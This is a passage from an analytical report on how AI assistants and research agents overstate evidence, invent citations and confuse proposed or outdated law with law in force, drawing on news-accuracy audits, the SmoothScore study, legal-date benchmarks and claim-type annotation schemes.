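Copilot made a similar mistake for Czech Radio when it stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a politician, Alexandr Vondra, gave that as his opinion. Perplexity took a line from a satirical column about the social shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla and reported it to Radio France as a fact about French society.

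An editor could fix all of these by restoring the attribution, but other omissions are harder to spot. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the Survey had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". Gemini named the right agency and figure but left out the probability, so a reader can't tell how likely such a toll was under the forecast. The EBU discusses this case under context, not opinion, so the 6% leaves out many answers that overstate the status of a claim.

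AI systems can also make strong evidence look weak. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is about 11%. The researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

### How much weight the 6% can bear

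The share of answers judged to confuse opinion with fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so chance explains some of the spread. But if the true rate had been 6% everywhere, nearly all the broadcasters would have fallen between about 2% and 10%. The rest of the spread must come from differences in language, in the sources available to the assistants, or in how strictly the journalists judged. The EBU tried to get the journalists to apply the scale consistently but thinks some differences probably remained. It also warns that it did not design the study to compare countries.

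The type of question made a large difference. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. These figures don't isolate opinion presented as fact, but they suggest that assistants do worse when a question needs interpretation. Policy papers deal largely with such questions, so their rate could well be higher than the average for news.

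The wording of the prompts may have raised some rates. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the assistants sometimes responded by crediting the broadcaster with other people's views. For example, Copilot attributed an analysis of forest-fire risk to Germany's ZDF when it was the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. But the questions came from ordinary audience searches and were not chosen to trip the assistants up.

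The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including some that individual broadcasters had added. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation instead of the accurate reply, "we don't know". Such answers can present conjecture as fact, and the opinion rating catches this only if the conjecture reads like somebody's opinion.

All of these results are for free products from mid-2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. The problem may already have been shrinking then. BBC journalists found problems separating opinion from fact in 12% of answers in December 2024, and in 3% of the BBC's share of the answers in the new round. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and 3% of 237 answers is about seven answers. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round, so switching to free ones should, if anything,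 have made the second result worse.

Repeating the research would show whether the improvement lasted. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared. The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which put 2,100 factual questions from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots in February 2026. It measures accuracy, so it can't show whether chatbots have become better at recognising an opinion.

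The EBU's journalists also did not rate ordinary news articles on the same scale, so there is no human baseline. Some of those articles would surely have failed too.

### Measuring overstatement in long reports

A policy paper more closely resembles the output of a deep research agent, an AI system that searches many documents and writes a long report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines how such systems treat mixed evidence. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

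An ordinary citation check would miss many of these claims, because it asks whether a source supports a sentence, and for a smoothed claim some source usually does. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore built a scoring method, SmoothScore, that also looks for what the report left out. Their running example is a report on AI image generation. It concluded that building pictures out of discrete units called tokens, much as a language model builds text, looked more promising than designs based on Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. SmoothScore handles such a conclusion in five steps:

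1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions and keeps whatever each one says about its own confidence and scope.
2. Two AI agents go through the documents that the report cites. A "support agent" collects evidence for the conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" collects evidence that limits or contradicts it. In the example, the support agent found that Emu3, a token-based model, beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings. The skeptic agent found a table in the Emu3 paper itself in which Emu3 scored lower on another test.
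3. The program works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents discuss, such as performance and efficiency, and merges duplicates.
4. It files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it supports. Both Emu3 results end up together.
5. A judge, which is also a language model, compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

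Writers usually need to say that a result holds under some conditions and fails under others. Counting the documents for and against a conclusion would be simpler, but a count can't show this.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench, with 63 to 65 reports and at least 400 conclusions per system:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
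|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The two GPT models also did best on the other three sets, and Gemini did worst. Most of the flagged conclusions scored 3, so the typical failure is a missing condition or a somewhat overstated result. Scores of 5 were rare except for QUEST, where they reached about 7% on one set.

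Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more. Gemini wrote the longest reports and cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models. But within a single system, the number of documents cited made almost no difference, so it probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, and asking an agent to cite less probably wouldn't help.

### The forms that overstatement takes

Singha Roy and colleagues call one of three recurring patterns unsupported composition, in which an agent combines separate results into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report claimed that three techniques for making models more efficient would together prevent delays even in very large models. Its sources had shown that each technique could help in particular settings, but none had tested all three together.

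Scope expansion means stating a result without its conditions. One agent wrote that a family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is easier to adapt to specialist tasks. Its sources reported savings only in particular comparisons, and many of the models were at least as large as their rivals. Premature closure presents a question as settled, with words such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach". One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, although its sources showed that performance still fell as the data became more uneven.

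Suppose a policy paper reports that audits reduced accidents in aviation, licensing reduced them in medicine and incident reporting reduced them in chemical plants, and then concludes that a law combining all three would prevent accidents with AI. Even if all the citations were correct, the conclusion would still be a large inference, but it would read like another finding because it follows three of them.

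The wording of a user's question can encourage smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more of it in answers to questions about which of two approaches was more promising and why. Such questions presuppose a winner, and the agent then drops qualifications to justify its choice. Requests for an overview had a similar effect, because the agent generalised from one finding to the whole topic. An official who asks a research agent which model of AI regulation works better, and why, is therefore more likely to get an answer that leaves out qualifications.

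### Full documents and better instructions

Part of the explanation seems to be that agents read little of what they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Otherwise, Luna's search tool gave it snippets with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph. A snippet may well include a study's main result but is much less likely to include its limitations.

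Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by having both models write their reports again. In some conditions, they turned off web search and gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited. In some conditions, they told the model to match each claim to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions across the 61 questions that scored 3 or more.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
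|---|---|---|
| Web search, original instructions | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, calibration instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents, original instructions | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, calibration instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combination produced a larger improvement than the sum of the two separate improvements. A plausible reason is that a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen, and may leave out one it has seen unless asked to include it. The instructions alone helped Sonnet 5 noticeably but barely changed Luna.

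This requires no new model training, so anyone drafting policy papers with these tools can attach the full documents and ask for calibrated claims today. Even so, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions remained materially overstated.

Singha Roy and colleagues say that the better-calibrated reports kept the same central message and only added the missing limits, but their own example suggests that the message changed too. The question was how an AI system can keep learning without losing what it already knows. The original report advised that "Protection should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The new version listed several options, starting with frozen parts of the network, which the original had ruled out. The new version was better because the evidence supported both approaches, but a reader would act on the two versions differently.

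In another test, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their existing reports, and a separate model marked the results against criteria written by experts. Revising without new material hardly raised the marks. Revising with the evidence SmoothScore had collected raised them by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. The full documents raised them slightly less, though they were at least five times as long. A drafting tool could perhaps routinely give the model a short file of counter-evidence before it finalises a conclusion.

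### Reasons to doubt the exact figures

Two people scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They chose the same score 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 96% of the time. The judge chose the same score as one of them 56% of the time and came within a point 93% of the time. But where the judge found material smoothing, that person agreed in only 62% of cases. If the same proportion held for Sonnet 5, its 59.5% would fall to about 37%. This correction is too simple because it ignores any overstated conclusions the judge missed, but it suggests how uncertain the percentages are. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable, because the same judge scored them all.

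SmoothScore also compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites, so an agent that cites one side of a dispute and summarises it carefully could get a perfect score. It is also unclear how well the method would catch claims presented as less certain than the evidence warrants. The judge mainly looks for conclusions that leave out conditions or contrary evidence, so a report might score well even if it hedged every claim and was useless as a result.

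The four sets contain mostly scientific and technical questions, where conclusions can be checked against experiments. Policy questions also involve statutes, value judgements and other people's proposals, and nobody has shown how the judge would score those. I suspect agents do no better on them, but the data can't show whether that is true.

### Summaries and citations

Overstatement also occurs when a model summarizes a single document. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared about 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did.

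The researchers looked for three ways a summary can change a study's claims. It can turn a result about the people in the study into a statement about people in general, a past-tense result into a present-tense truth, or a description into advice. For example, "Patients who took the drug recovered sooner" becomes "the drug speeds recovery", and then "doctors should prescribe the drug". The last step changes the claim type from an empirical finding to a proposal, although the summary still appears to be reporting the study.

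Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and describe the models' as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This slightly overstates the result, because the underlying figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, and odds are not probabilities. If human writers overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, that ratio would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times as often.

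They also found that asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common. Two differences may explain why the later calibration instructions succeeded when this request did not. Those instructions told the model to match its claims to the evidence, whereas a general request for accuracy does not direct it to the scope of its claims. The models given the general request were also at least a year older.

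DeepTRACE, an audit method by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), breaks an answer into statements and checks them against the sources the answer lists. Deep research agents made many statements that their sources didn't support, and their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. They also gave one-sided answers to debate questions. Those questions are probably closer to policy writing than anything in the SmoothScore sets, because informed people disagree about the answers.

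Onweller and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that citations often linked to working, relevant pages that did not support the claims. A reviewer who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages has learned very little about whether the claims are supported. Even when a cited page does support a claim, the other sources may not agree with it. Singha Roy and colleagues set out to measure whether they do.

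### Invented sources in government documents

Some of the evidence in several recent government documents apparently did not exist. The fullest public record of this is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). In June 2026 the department issued notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required recipients to teach "body literacy", by which they meant knowing how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

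On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. He wrote that some of the health studies in the notices appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

The claims in this story are not equally well supported. The count of bad citations comes from the plaintiffs' declaration, quoted by the court, according to which five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited: two seemed to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals. The claim that the department used AI is inferred from what the citations look like, and the court did not find it as a fact. The ruling is preliminary, and Cooper warned that tentative conclusions at this stage may not last. The citations were one of many problems, which also included undefined terms and a failure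 to explain why the policy had changed.

News coverage dropped some of these distinctions. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) kept the word "appear" and described the citations as "suspected" AI output, but the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) presented the suspicion as fact. The headline also described the injunction as an order about AI, when it actually stops the department from applying its new grant policy while the case continues. The article also quotes a passage that attributes the plaintiffs' count to the judge.

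In May 2025, the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health workforce plan written by the consultancy Deloitte. That November, a local news site, The Independent, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were to research papers that don't exist. Deloitte Canada replied that it had not used AI to write the report but had used it selectively to support a small number of citations. It did not say that AI invented the missing papers, though that is a natural inference.

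South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after journalists found fictitious sources in its reference list. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had gone in without proper checks. Although he was the minister responsible for the draft, this was still an inference, and he properly marked it as one by saying "most plausible".

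### From conjecture to apparent finding

An invented source misleads readers because they take a citation to mean that somebody has measured something. In the American notices, the department itself conceded a "near absence" of educational standards for body literacy. An accurate version might have said that the department believed in the approach (an inference) and wanted to find out whether it worked (a proposal). With footnotes to health studies, the same belief looked like an empirical finding.

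Readers can correct an exaggerated account of a real study by looking the study up. If the study is invented, they won't find it, and they may blame a paywall or a misprint. They are more likely to do so when the invented title resembles that of a real article, because the search turns something up. The false source can also spread. Singha Roy and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) in which a single misleading document led research agents to false conclusions, and an official policy paper is the sort of document an agent would trust.

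Deloitte said that correcting the citations would not affect its report's findings. That may be true if other evidence supports the findings. But it could also mean that the citations never supported anything and somebody added them to conclusions already written. A reader can't tell which unless the report shows the evidence for each finding.

We can't tell from these cases how often AI invents sources in government documents. They came to light because plaintiffs or reporters had a reason to check, and nobody knows what share of other documents would fail the same check. Invented sources are also unusually easy to expose, because a reader can look up whether a journal published an article. A conclusion that goes further than the evidence in the real studies it cites is unlikely to make the news. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of government documents,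 establish which of them involved AI, and check every citation. They would also need to check documents that people wrote without AI, because human authors get citations wrong too.

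## Can models tell law in force from law that is only proposed?

A citation to a real law can still mislead the reader if that law is not yet in force. No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models mistake pending bills for enacted law. Researchers have tested a related skill, which is identifying the version of a law that applied on a given date. Models often get this wrong when they answer from memory, and in the largest test they strongly favoured the newer version. They do far better when a search tool supplies the text for the right date.

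Early research on AI legal errors focused on invented cases, such as those ChatGPT generated for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure. Suppose someone has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model could say yes and cite a real rule that gives 30 days, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check that the cited rule exists and concerns appeals would miss the error.

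Under their scheme, a source supports a legal claim only if it exists, backs the claim, applies to the place and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status the system attributes to it. They tried the scheme on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so it offers a way to score models but no evidence yet of how well models perform.

### What "established law" requires

Besides a jurisdiction and a date, the label "established law" depends on the stage a rule has reached. Even the jurisdiction can be less obvious than it looks. An EU regulation binds companies directly, but an EU directive generally binds them only after their own country has passed a law to carry it out. Most legal systems have some version of these stages:

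| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Somebody has formally proposed the rule | The duty to track chips in the Chip Security Act |
| Adopted | The lawmakers have approved it | The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI, in mid-July 2026 |
| In force | It has become part of the law | The EU's AI Act since 1 August 2024 |
| Applicable | People have to comply with it | The US licence requirement for chips since 19 November 2026 |
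| Stayed | A court has suspended it | The US grant conditions that a judge blocked in August 2026 |
| Repealed | A later rule has removed it | The AI Diffusion Rule since November 2026 |

A rule can be in force for years before anyone has to comply with it, and a repealed rule can still apply to a dispute about events that happened while it was in force.

Soft law never reaches these stages. The term covers standards that governments endorse without making them binding, such as the OECD's principles on AI. Companies' voluntary commitments are outside established law too. "The company has promised to test its models" is an empirical finding about a promise, and "companies should test their models" is a proposal. Soft law can still matter legally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act lets developers rely on it to show that they comply with its requirements.

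### The law as it is and the law as it should be

Lawyers call the law as it is *lex lata* and the law as it should be *lex ferenda*. The sentence "A state must warn its neighbours before it releases a dangerous pollutant" could be either, and a reader can't tell which from the grammar.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of 34 legal experts, both codifies existing international law and develops new law. Its 1947 statute defines codification as stating more precisely the rules that already have extensive state practice behind them. Progressive development means drafting treaties on subjects that international law doesn't yet regulate, or on which practice is still thin. The statute sets out a separate procedure for each, but the Commission found that most topics needed some of both and largely stopped separating them. Its commentaries sometimes say where a draft goes beyond existing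 practice. In 2017 members disagreed about whether a draft article on exceptions to the immunity of foreign officials reflected existing law. The Commission settled the matter by a vote of 21 to 8, with one abstention.

A draft can also state existing law. The International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001, and governments have never turned them into a treaty, yet international courts cite several of them as custom that already binds states. A model that labelled every draft a proposal would mislabel those articles. Treating "shall" as a sign of binding law would also cause errors, because drafters use the word before anyone adopts their text.

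Taranukhin and Shwartz have a sensible rule for writers who argue for a change in the law, though an argument that follows it can still lose in court. The rule is that writers should state the current law accurately, mark the change as an argument and disclose the authority against it.

### One deadline in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts special duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026.

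In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved the text in June, and the Council gave final approval by the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

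The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the 2027 date for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, also shows the Act applying in part now and taking full effect in 2028.

Here are the correct labels for two sentences about stand-alone systems, depending on when somebody writes them:

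| Date of writing | "Providers must comply from 2 August 2026" | "Providers must comply from 2 December 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Established law: in force, not yet applicable | No such rule, and no formal proposal for one |
| 1 June 2026 | Established law: in force, not yet applicable | Proposal: provisional deal |
| 5 December 2026 | Out of date: the amendment has replaced it | Established law: in force, not yet applicable |

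A writer who said that "EU law requires providers of recruitment software" to meet these duties, without giving the date, would overstate their status on all three days. Between 8 and 27 July 2026, the new deadline was hard to label as either a proposal or law in force, because the EU had adopted it but it wasn't yet binding. "Adopted, not yet in force" would have been more informative than either label.

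The sources' wording would not have helped a model much. When the deal was still provisional, the Parliament statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* already read "The law postpones the application of certain parts of the AI Act". Leaseurope, a trade federation, wrote after the June votes that the duties "will apply" from the new dates, and only afterwards mentioned that the text still had to be published and enter into force. An agent that reads short search snippets could easily miss that caveat. Even AKOS describes the "entry into force" of the high-risk rules as postponed, although it was their application date that moved.

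Older text causes a different problem. Guides from 2024 and 2025 correctly gave August 2026 as the deadline, and a model that learned from them will probably repeat that date unless it searches.

### What models remember about versions of a statute

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese law without a search tool. Three of its nine tasks concern when versions of a statute were in force. A model had to give the date a version took effect (485 questions), name the version in force on a given date (452), or say whether a given version was in force on a given date (480). Li and colleagues generated the questions by rule from public records of each statute's history, then checked them by hand.

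They ran most of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | In force? Without reasoning | In force? With reasoning | Which version? Without reasoning | Which version? With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 90.8% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
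| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 92.9% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.8% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| LegalOne-8B | 54.8% | 86.9% | 24.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 37.4% |

Without reasoning, the models did rather poorly on the yes-or-no questions, since guessing would get about half of them right. Yet they seem to have had much of the knowledge they needed. GPT-5.4 gave the exact day a version took effect in 78.6% of cases, which is harder than saying whether the version was in force. It apparently couldn't recall the relevant dates and compare them with the date in the question when it had to answer in one word. Reasoning gives it room to make that comparison, and a roughly correct date is often enough to get the answer right.

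To name the version of a statute, a model has to recall an exact label such as "2009 Amendment", which it can't work out by comparing dates. On average, 85% of the errors on this task had the right statute but the wrong version. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 usually made this error by leaving the version out, which the test treated as naming the original statute. With reasoning, it left the version out less often, but it added a version label where none belonged in 19% of these errors, up from 8%. DeepSeek and LegalOne did improve on the task with reasoning, but no model scored above 61%.

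An analyst can therefore put some trust in a reasoning model's answer to "Was the 2009 version in force in March 2012?", but should look up the answer to "Which version was in force?"

Some of the yes-or-no questions are about law that had been passed but was not yet in force, which is close to proposed law. One asks whether China's Arbitration Law was in force on 25 July 1995. The legislature had passed it in August 1994, but it took effect only in September 1995, so the correct answer is no. Li and colleagues do not score such questions separately from those about statutes that a later version had replaced.

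### When nobody asks about the date

The questions in LexKairos draw the model's attention to the date. Requests for policy papers usually don't, and neither do the cases in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). That paper uses 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The law at the time of the events generally governs a dispute, so a court that hears a case in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the old law.

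Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims in each case and asked which provisions applied. They scored each answer by taking every provision that either the model or the court chose and calculating the share that both chose in the same version. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new Code where an older statute governed.

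The models mostly gave correct answers when tested on the law directly. When shown a provision on its own, they identified the statute it came from 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when the new Code covers earlier events, though there were only 16 such questions. More reasoning did not reliably help them apply the law. On the old-law cases, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 2% to 24% but lowered the score of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, from 29% to 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3% at every reasoning setting.

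It worked better to remind the models briefly to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, without giving them a rule for choosing. GPT-5.4's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 24% to 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 14% to about 50%. Claude's rose only to between 10% and 13%. These gains are on old-law cases, where any push towards older law would raise the score, so they may overstate the benefit for a mixed set of cases.

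The reminder also explains why reasoning was so useful in LexKairos but so unreliable here. With a stronger version of the reminder, Qwen3-80B scored 51% when it reasoned and 7% when it didn't; without any reminder, reasoning had lowered its score. A reasoning model can often work out the answer once it is prompted to consider dates, but it may not consider them on its own. For policy drafting, this suggests telling the model to state the stage and date of every rule it mentions, though nobody has tested that instruction on bills.

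The direction of any error is also unclear. The Chinese models may have favored the new Code because it was new, or because it was the law discussed most in their training data. For the AI Act, the first explanation predicts an error toward the newer deadline, and the second predicts an error toward the older one, which is probably still more familiar.

### Giving the model the right text

A search tool often does not solve the problem, because most legal collections hold only the current text. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models on 209 questions about past French tax rules, such as the value of an allowance in a particular year. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. When the search covered every dated version and selected the one for the year in the question, they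 answered 98.3% correctly.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in practice, because Cymbler and colleagues had kept only questions that no model could answer from memory and had removed those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more useful because it means that the models could read the law well enough once they had the right version.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured a smaller effect on 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister died. The law at the time did not cover siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model correctly rejected the claim when given the old text but accepted it when given the current text.

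Across 13 models, reading the current text of an amended section lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. The score fell by 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule itself, but did not fall when it had changed only the wording. On questions about repealed sections, it fell by 0.79 points. Access to a search tool for the law of the right date recovered part of the loss, but only for models that used it.

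A writer on present policy usually wants the current text, so these results apply only partly. The risk for that writer is that the search returns a rule that isn't in force yet. Cymbler and colleagues call this "future-law leakage" and don't test for it, although their collection includes tax provisions that France has enacted but postponed, some until 2031.

Search results can be wrong about a rule's status. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% right from memory and 97.5% right when given the two acts. The researchers then changed the acts' effective dates, scope and links between provisions so that the text pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 14%, well below chance, even though the prompt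 allowed the model to disregard misleading text.

Accepting an altered statute is an understandable error when a model has no way to check the text. But a law firm's summary written before an amendment could cause much the same error, and many such summaries are online.

### Rules that the main text leaves out

Having the current statute may not be enough to answer even a question about today's law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied a Korean law that decides which firms count as small or medium-sized. New size limits took effect in January 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision expired years ago but still appears in the addenda at the end of the decree. A reader who looked only at the main text would have misclassified these firms from 2015.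 Today, a reader would misclassify them by assuming that the whole decree is still in force.

Bae compared written versions of the rule with what 1,677 listed firms had reported about their own status. For the years when the transitional provision was in effect, Bae's own version agreed with the firms' reports 83% to 86% of the time without the provision, and about 90% of the time with it and a smaller related rule. Bae then had four models write the rule as a computer program from different selections of the law. In the comparison planned in advance, no selection was better across all four models, but the transitional provision still made a large difference in some cases. For firms it covered in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs agreed with the disclosures 93.5% of the time when the selection included the provision and 34.8% when the model had only a fixed list of main provisions.

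The study tests programs and company records, so it gives little evidence about how a model would word a paper. But it shows a limit of the label "established law". Lawyers can read one sentence of the Korean provision in two ways, and Bae found no court or ministry that had settled which is right. Of the 189 yearly reports for which the two readings give different results, 130 fit one and 59 fit the other. A claim about what the provision meant for these firms was therefore an inference, even though the provision itself was certainly law.

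### The missing test on bills

Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only nine record which version of a statute the correct answer relies on. The researchers concluded that none of the 53 grades a model on the version of the law, but LexKairos, which is on their list, does. The recent tests that deal with dates mostly concern past versions of enacted statutes.

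Bills could be easier for a model to identify than old versions of statutes. They usually have a number and a public record of their progress, and the word "bill" often appears in the title. But a model can't tell from a bill's provisions whether it has passed, because the text can be identical the day before and the day after, whereas old and new versions of a statute differ in their wording. Many bills also fail without any announcement, so a search may find plenty of articles about what a bill "would" do and none about its failure.

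A direct test would need questions about the same provision before and after it became law, with and without a search tool. The AI Act's deadline would be a good example. A model asked to answer as of 1 June 2026 should give August 2026 as the deadline in force and December 2027 as a proposed one, even though almost everything written since July gives December 2027 as the law.

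## Can models recognise what kind of claim a sentence makes?

A reader usually can't tell from a provision's wording whether it has become law. Wording is more helpful for other claims, since "should" often marks a proposal and "will" a forecast. Models can learn to use such cues. In one test on parliamentary speech, a small model trained on about 4,000 labelled sentences chose the same label as a human annotator 77% of the time, though the labels recorded only whether a statement was worth fact-checking. Nobody seems to have tested a model on the four claim types, or tested the strongest models of 2026 on the nearest equivalents.

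Models have more trouble separating a claim from somebody's belief in it. This matters for policy writing because the writer of a memo often has to report an agency's view without adopting it.

### Labels for comments, speeches and news

The labels closest to policy writing come from Park and Cardie, in *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*. Their material was 731 online comments from consumers, debt collectors and others on US rules for debt collection. Annotators split the comments into 4,931 sentences and clauses and gave each one of five labels:

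- fact: an objective statement that evidence could verify (785)
- testimony: the writer's own experience (1,117)
- value: a value judgement that doesn't say what anyone should do (2,182)
- policy: a specific course of action to take (815)
- reference: a citation or link (32)

Park and Cardie wanted to find claims that lack the right kind of support, since evidence can prove a fact but a policy needs a reason. Their goal is close to choosing a label by what the reader should check next.

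Two annotators labelled each comment independently. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They mostly disagreed about how to separate value judgements from facts or testimony. One commenter wrote, "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process", which is both a complaint and a statement about the law, so the annotators had to guess which the writer mainly meant. Proposals seem to have caused less trouble. They may be harder to spot in policy papers, where they are often worded as facts, as in "Effective oversight requires independent audits".

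The scheme has no label for law or for forecasts. One of its sample facts is a legal claim, that courts have let debt collectors use arbitration to escape a rule on where they may sue. It excludes forecasts from "fact" because nobody can verify a forecast when the writer makes it. Eidelman and Grom (2019), in *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, later built a much larger collection from comments on regulations, with millions of sentences labelled partly by machine.

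Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, include both law and forecasts. They labelled 4,987 Hebrew sentences from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Their claim types are personal experience, quantity, correlation or causation, current laws or rules of operation, prediction, and other claims. They also have labels for sentences that make no claim and for "irrealis mood", which covers things that a speaker wishes, orders or imagines.

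Goldin and colleagues compared how three linguists labelled the same 100 sentences. The linguists disagreed about which claims 35 of the sentences contained. On the other 65, they agreed about which claims were worth checking with a kappa of 0.58, another measure that allows for chance. For the whole group of labels that includes claim type, all three matched on only 31% of sentences. This standard is strict, because a difference on any label in the group counts as a failure, but the result doesn't suggest that claim types are obvious to careful readers.

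The third scheme labels where claims come from. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2026), in *FACTAPPEAL*, took 3,226 sentences from English-language news and marked which words state a fact, whether the writer appeals to a source for it, and what kind of source it is, such as an official, a witness, an expert or a document. The two annotators' word-by-word agreement had a kappa of 0.82 overall and 0.70 for facts with a source.

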